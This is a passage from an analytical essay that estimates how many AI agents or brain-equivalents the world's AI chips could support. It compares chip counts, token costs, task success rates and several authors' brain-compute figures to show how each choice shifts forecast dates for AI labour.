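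Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents without converting their output into human thought. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this fast memory, which sits beside an AI chip, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, and how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

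This count treats each running agent as one worker. That narrows the range to a factor of five, partly because it leaves out how much a person gets done in the same time. Li and Bye compare hours and conclude that the agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. However, an agent may produce several times as much in an hour as a person does, or nothing useful.

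Memory also limits how many agents each chip can run. A model stores intermediate results for every token in an agent's record to avoid recomputing them. For Kimi K2.6, these results take about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the model's weights fill half a terabyte. The rest can hold about 46,000 records of 8,000 tokens, but only about 2,900 records of 128,000 tokens.

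For this reason, FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast the population of agents can grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations, which a hardware-only count in brains would track, grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), another article on iXBT, says the year ended in the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that one GB300 can run eight times as many agents as an H200, an older Nvidia chip, although the GB300's advantage in arithmetic is much smaller.

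The 4.6 figure comes from a model of the hardware in which every agent has a record of 262,000 tokens. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, Kimi K3 on GB300 chips, the system produced about half the predicted output. If newer chips fall further short than older ones, because programmers have had less time to adapt software to them, the real growth was slower. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from the next generation, which should run 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300.

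### From a person's speed to a person's job

None of these counts tests whether the agents complete their tasks. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

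Seven million agents that succeed on 15.8% of projects save less work than 1.1 million employees (15.8% of 7 million) would do, because somebody has to check which projects succeeded. Suppose each project takes a freelancer 20 hours and a client one hour to check. For 100 projects, a success rate of 15.8% saves 316 hours of freelance work and checking takes 100 hours, for a net saving of 216 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agents save only 50 hours, which is less than the time spent checking. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a large population of agents useful without any new chips.

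Freelance projects are a hard test because many require visual judgement that office work doesn't, but the newest models also fall short on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it sets for an employee. The tasks came from one small organisation, so the result is weak evidence of how often the models would fail elsewhere.

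In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. A token-based count of workers is most believable for tasks like these, which someone had already separated from the rest of a job and described well enough to delegate.

A large number of digital workers might matter most in AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once and that Claude, its model, led 26% of its AI research and development. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The 30,000 figure counts every running program equally, whether it is repeating a failed test or planning an experiment. The 26% is closer to a measure of jobs, but it depends on what the raters counted as leading.

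Epoch AI estimated that all the frontier AI companies together had around 10,000 staff in 2025, not all of them researchers. Seven million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one. Phil Trammell, also at Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing up a problem, coordinating the work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. This extends the doubt Sandberg raised about emulated researchers. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, most of the seven million will have to wait for its results.

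### The price of a token and the price of a finished task

Whether a company would use these workers depends on what a finished piece of work costs:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

The formula assumes that recognising a failed attempt adds no cost. For METR's hour-long tasks, Epoch AI multiplied a price of $10 per million tokens by 100,000 to 1 million tokens per attempt, which gives $1 to $10 per attempt. A software engineer would charge $50 to $100 for the same hour. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the AI would cost $10 to $100 per completed task and lose much of its price advantage.

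A model with cheaper tokens can thus cost more per completed task. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. If Kimi K2.6 needs ten times as many tokens for each success, GPT-5.5 costs less per success. Comparisons of GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 have reached contradictory conclusions about cost, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the result depends on the prompt, how long the model reasons and the software around it.

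Token use is also hard to predict. Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, mentions research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold. In an experiment he describes with Llama 3.1 70B, an agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Both set-ups used the same model, so the same chips could have run more than twice as many agents with only a change in how the work was organised.

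Many of the tokens that agents process come from stored prompts that they are reading again. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, according to August 2026 figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stored prompts accounted for more than 85% of the agents' tokens, and without them the agents' total drops to about 1.1 trillion. Stored tokens cost much less than new ones, so an agent's bill grows more slowly than its token count. But they still occupy memory, which reduces the number of agents a rack can hold.

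The conversions give very different results for the same budget. Some of Apple's software engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. That equals 21 extra workers per engineer at human thinking speed, but only 0.6 to 6 at the rate GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. If the true number were 21, each worker would cost $14 a day and Apple would have good reason to raise the limit.

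The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Much of that saving comes from using smaller models that match last year's large ones. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size is growing only 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise. A company that keeps giving AI the same tasks will then pay less each year, while one that moves to the largest model to take on longer tasks may pay more per token, use more tokens per attempt and get fewer workers from the same chips.

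## One stock of chips under every definition, and what it does to forecast dates

At the end of March 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. The comparison uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s because each is about 2.3 times as fast. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so the whole stock performs

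20.2 million × 1.979 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^22 operations per second

Epoch AI had traced only 5.2 million of the 20.2 million to specific data centres. It infers the rest from chip sales, which it estimates from company accounts and reported prices, usually with a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. Some of the chips may not yet be installed. The total also includes retired chips, but these matter little because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means two-thirds of it was added that year. The count excludes phones, personal computers and games consoles.

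### The same chips in each author's unit

If the chips do useful work 30% of the time, they supply 1.2 × 10^22 operations a second. The table divides this figure by each author's unit, treating every operation as one FLOP, with two exceptions. The rows for Shiller use 0.01% of peak capacity, one of the shares he considers. Epoch AI's count of workers uses 44% of the chips and a lower utilisation, about 12% of the 8-bit peak.

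| Case | FLOP/s per unit | What one unit is | How software is treated | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A machine that matches a brain | Expected to follow the hardware | 120 million |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | The capacity of one brain | Left out and forecast separately | 600,000 |
| Emulation, levels 4 to 6 | 10^18 to 10^25, as published | A running copy of a scanned brain | Needs a scan and update rules that nobody has | 12,000 to 0.001 |
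| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | A brain's worth of affordable hardware | Defined separately, with s = 1 as human-level | 1.2 million to 35,000, ignoring price |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | Enough hardware for a brain's tasks | Assumed | 12 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^16 | A copy of a trained model | Counted as training compute | 1.2 million, once trained |
| Davidson, 2023 | 10^16 in 2020, about 1.4 × 10^13 now | A copy of an AGI | Multiplied in as effective compute | 870 million, once trained |
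| Sharma, 2026 | 10^16 | A yardstick for capacity | Left out | 1.2 million |
| Shiller, whole brain | 10^15 | A digital mind | Assumed | 4,000 |
| Shiller, Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10^12 | A digital mind | Assumed to be as small as an existing model | 2.9 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Measured in tokens | Eight hours of human work a day | GPT-5 as it ran in 2025 | 130 million |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10^20 to 10^21 | The computing of one brain | Treated as a chance of success | 120 to 12 |

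Moravec's unit gives a count of 120 million for this stock of chips and Epoch AI's method gives 130 million, but the agreement is a coincidence. Moravec's count doesn't depend on whether language models exist, while Epoch AI's depends on how many tokens GPT-5 uses for a given amount of work. The two conversions behind Epoch AI's figure give anywhere from 44 million to 1.5 billion workers on the same stock.

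Four other rows give about a million because their authors chose figures near 10^16. Under Sharma's definition, the 1.2 million describes only the hardware. Cotra's copies require a trained model, and with 2020 methods her short-horizon training run of 10^31 FLOP would occupy every AI chip in the world for 26 years. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same run would take 13 days, but her medium-horizon run would take 109 years even with those gains.

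At Nebius's October 2026 price for an H100, an hour of computing at the low end of AI Impacts' range for the brain costs less than a $100 hourly wage, and an hour at the high end costs more. By the project's definition, the stock therefore contains 1.2 million affordable brain-equivalents if the low estimate is right and none if the high estimate is right.

Davidson's row is 700 times higher than Cotra's only because of the assumption that the computing needed to run a model has fallen threefold a year since 2020, as fast as the computing needed to train one. If larger models have offset all of that reduction, his row also falls to 1.2 million.

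The table also treats all the units in a row as equal. Shiller suggests weighting them by scoring each AI system from 1 to 3 on his five traits, adding the scores, squaring the sum and dividing by 225, so that a system with full marks counts as one. A simple companion with a total of 7 counts as 0.22. If all 2.9 million minds in the Llama-2 row scored 7, they would count as roughly 600,000 full minds. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, but he has no measurement to support squaring over another formula.

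### Reading one chip's data sheet

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice the speed used above. The listed speed applies only when half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves the listed speed because most uses of the chip cannot take advantage of this sparsity.

| How to read the H100's speed | FLOP/s | Brains per chip at 10^15 FLOP/s |
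|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 4 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 2 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1 |
| 8-bit, 30% utilisation | 5.9 × 10^14 | 0.6 |
| 8-bit, 5% utilisation | 9.9 × 10^13 | 0.1 |
| 64-bit | 3.4 × 10^13 | 0.03 |

One H100 therefore equals anywhere from a thirtieth of a brain to four brains, even with a fixed estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Epoch AI's comparisons between chips would change little with 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, since most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The stock would still be about 20 million H100s. But the brain estimate does not depend on the chip's number format, so the same stock would equal half as many brains.

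The right number format depends on the program. If 8 bits are precise enough for a synapse, as Carlsmith guesses, the 8-bit speed is appropriate. A level-5 emulation calculates voltages inside each neuron, so it is more like a scientific simulation, which commonly uses 64 bits. The world's chips could run 1.2 such emulations at the 8-bit speed, but only about a fiftieth of one if every chip slowed down as much as the H100 does in 64-bit arithmetic.

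Sparsity raises a similar problem with the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's figure leaves out the synapses that are silent at any given moment, but a chip can skip them only if they fall into the pattern its circuits support.

### From a larger unit to a later date

Suppose computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, and a forecaster predicts some event for the year when capacity reaches a threshold. If the brain figure turns out to be F times larger, the threshold also rises F-fold. Capacity must then grow by F again, which takes t further years, where g^t = F. This gives

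years of delay = log(F) / log(g)

Subtracting the lower threshold's waiting time T from the higher threshold's, both calculated with AI Impacts' formula, gives the same result.

The right value of g depends on the forecast. If the forecast is of when a brain's worth of hardware will cost $1,000, or as much as a wage, g should be the growth in computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates this growth at 37% a year for AI chips, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. Purchase prices suggest a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2023 and that a GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, costs $33,000 to $42,000. That is a gain in computing per dollar of about 44% a year over two years.

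A forecast of how many brains the world's chips will match depends on how fast the whole stock grows. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, then settle near 2.5-fold a year. The largest training run possible on one site depends more on the size of the biggest data centre. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

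| What grows | Yearly factor | Delay if the unit is 10 times larger | 10,000 times larger | 10 million times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.37 | 7 years | 29 years | 51 years |
| The world's stock of AI chips | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| The largest data centre | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| The chip stock, with software three times as efficient each year | 7.5 | 1.1 years | 4.6 years | 8 years |

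Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, and Sandberg and Bostrom's published figures for level-4 and level-6 emulation differ by a factor of ten million. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, at 30% utilisation it would match 8 billion brains, about the human population, in 2033 for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. The date is 2028 for a brain at 10^13 and 2038 for one at 10^17. Over that range, the count for 2026 falls from 1.2 billion brains to 120,000, but the forecast date moves by only ten years.

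Errors in counting the chips matter even less. If Epoch AI's estimate of the stock is off by a factor of two, the dates move by nine months. Switching between ignoring sparsity and including it also moves them by nine months. The choice between 8-bit and 64-bit arithmetic moves them by more than four years, or by about 13 years for a forecast based on price.

The delays for the chip stock are probably too short, because the stock cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Computing per dollar grows only 1.37-fold a year, so spending would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, or about 400-fold in ten years. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing at $102 billion in the year to January 2025. Four hundred times that is $41 trillion, around a third of the world's economic output. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year for five years and then only as fast as computing per dollar, using a figure for the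 brain's computing capacity that is 10,000 times larger delays the forecast by about 20 years instead of ten.

The brain figure has a larger effect on dates in Cotra's method, where Carlsmith's range changes the size of the training run by a factor of about 16 million. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, as she assumed, the run becomes affordable 19 years later at the top of the range than at the bottom. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the difference is seven years.

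### When the date does not depend on the brain

The formula can only move a date that depends on hardware, so it gives no date for AI while s is zero. Suppose somebody finishes human-level software in 2040, and it is as efficient as a brain. Under the three brain figures, there would be enough hardware for 8 billion workers in 2028, 2033 and 2038, but under all three, those workers could not exist until 2040. The brain figure would then affect only how many copies beyond 8 billion the chips could run that year.

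Once developers can measure R, the date depends on R instead of the brain figure. The tenfold range in GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks shifts the date when the stock can support any given number of workers by 2.5 years.

### The argument from a running cost of $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a very large estimate of the brain's computing capacity to argue that AI would probably remain too expensive. They were writing for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges gave chances of about 10% to 45% that AGI would arrive by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders translated this into a limit of $25 an hour, including the cost of running the system, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. They set the limit above what 90% of people earn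 so that their argument would not depend on a technicality about price.

They then multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The lowest is the 16% chance that running an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. Besides the brain figure of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, three inputs produce it:

- Chips in 2023 were about five powers of ten less cost-efficient than brains.
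- Chips would improve by at most about two powers of ten within 15 years.
- An AGI had an 80% chance of needing between a ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computing.

The two hardware inputs leave a thousandfold gap, so an AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computing capacity. If the uncertainty about its needs follows a bell curve in powers of ten, with 80% of the probability within four powers of ten of the brain's capacity in either direction, the chance that it needs a thousandth or less is 17%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined their own distributions and got 16%, so this simple calculation captures most of the step.

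Prices in 2026 agree with the paper's hardware inputs. At $4.50 an hour for an H100 and 30% utilisation, 10^20 FLOP/s costs about $760,000 an hour and 10^21 costs $7.6 million. That is 30,000 to 300,000 times the limit, or around five powers of ten. The paper's estimate of future progress also matches the recent trend, since a gain of 37% a year compounds to about 110-fold in 15 years. If that trend continued for the 20 years to 2043, the gain would be about 540-fold and the 16% would rise to 23%.

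The cost of electricity alone would exceed the limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s draw over 10 billion watts, and data centres use roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them. At 30% utilisation, a brain of 10^20 FLOP/s would then use about 225 million watts, which would cost more than $22,000 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

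A lower estimate of the brain's computing capacity changes the result. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the same rental price gives about $7.60 an hour, which is already below the limit. Carlsmith's figure is 5.5 powers of ten below the middle of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range, so the gap of three powers becomes a margin of 2.5, and the same bell curve gives a 79% chance of meeting the limit instead of 17%. A program as efficient as the brain would have met the limit in about 2023 with Carlsmith's figure, but would meet it only around 2060 to 2067 with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders'.

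Their overall probability changes much less, rising from 0.4% to 2% when 79% replaces 16%. The brain figure also affects the condition that industry can produce enough chips and power, to which they give a 46% chance. With a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, running a billion human-equivalents would take about 80 times the useful capacity of the 2026 stock, or five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Also treating that condition as certain brings the total to about 4%. Their remaining pessimism is about algorithms, faster learning, robots, regulation, war and other possible setbacks.

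Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. They reply that each of their estimates already assumes success in the earlier steps. In their forecast, for example, a world with AGI builds chip factories far faster but also faces a greater risk of war. They therefore did not treat the steps as independent, but it is hard to check whether they adjusted enough. An algorithm that needs only a thousandth of a brain's computing would probably also make training cheaper and robots easier to control, so success in one step should raise the probability of several others. They still thought AGI was likely to transform the economy by 2100.

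Language models now provide some direct evidence of how much computing an AI needs to do human work. If Kimi K2.6 reads eight tokens for each one it writes, and writes 8 to 280 tokens for each second of human work, it needs roughly 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Even the upper figure is at least 50 times lower than the bottom of the range to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned an 80% probability. But these figures apply only to work the model can do, and an AGI that could do nearly every job might need much more computing.

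Whether a finished job stays within the $25 limit also depends on how often attempts succeed. GPT-5 costs up to $10 an attempt on hour-long software tasks, and at $10 the average cost per finished job stays within the limit only if at least two attempts in five succeed.
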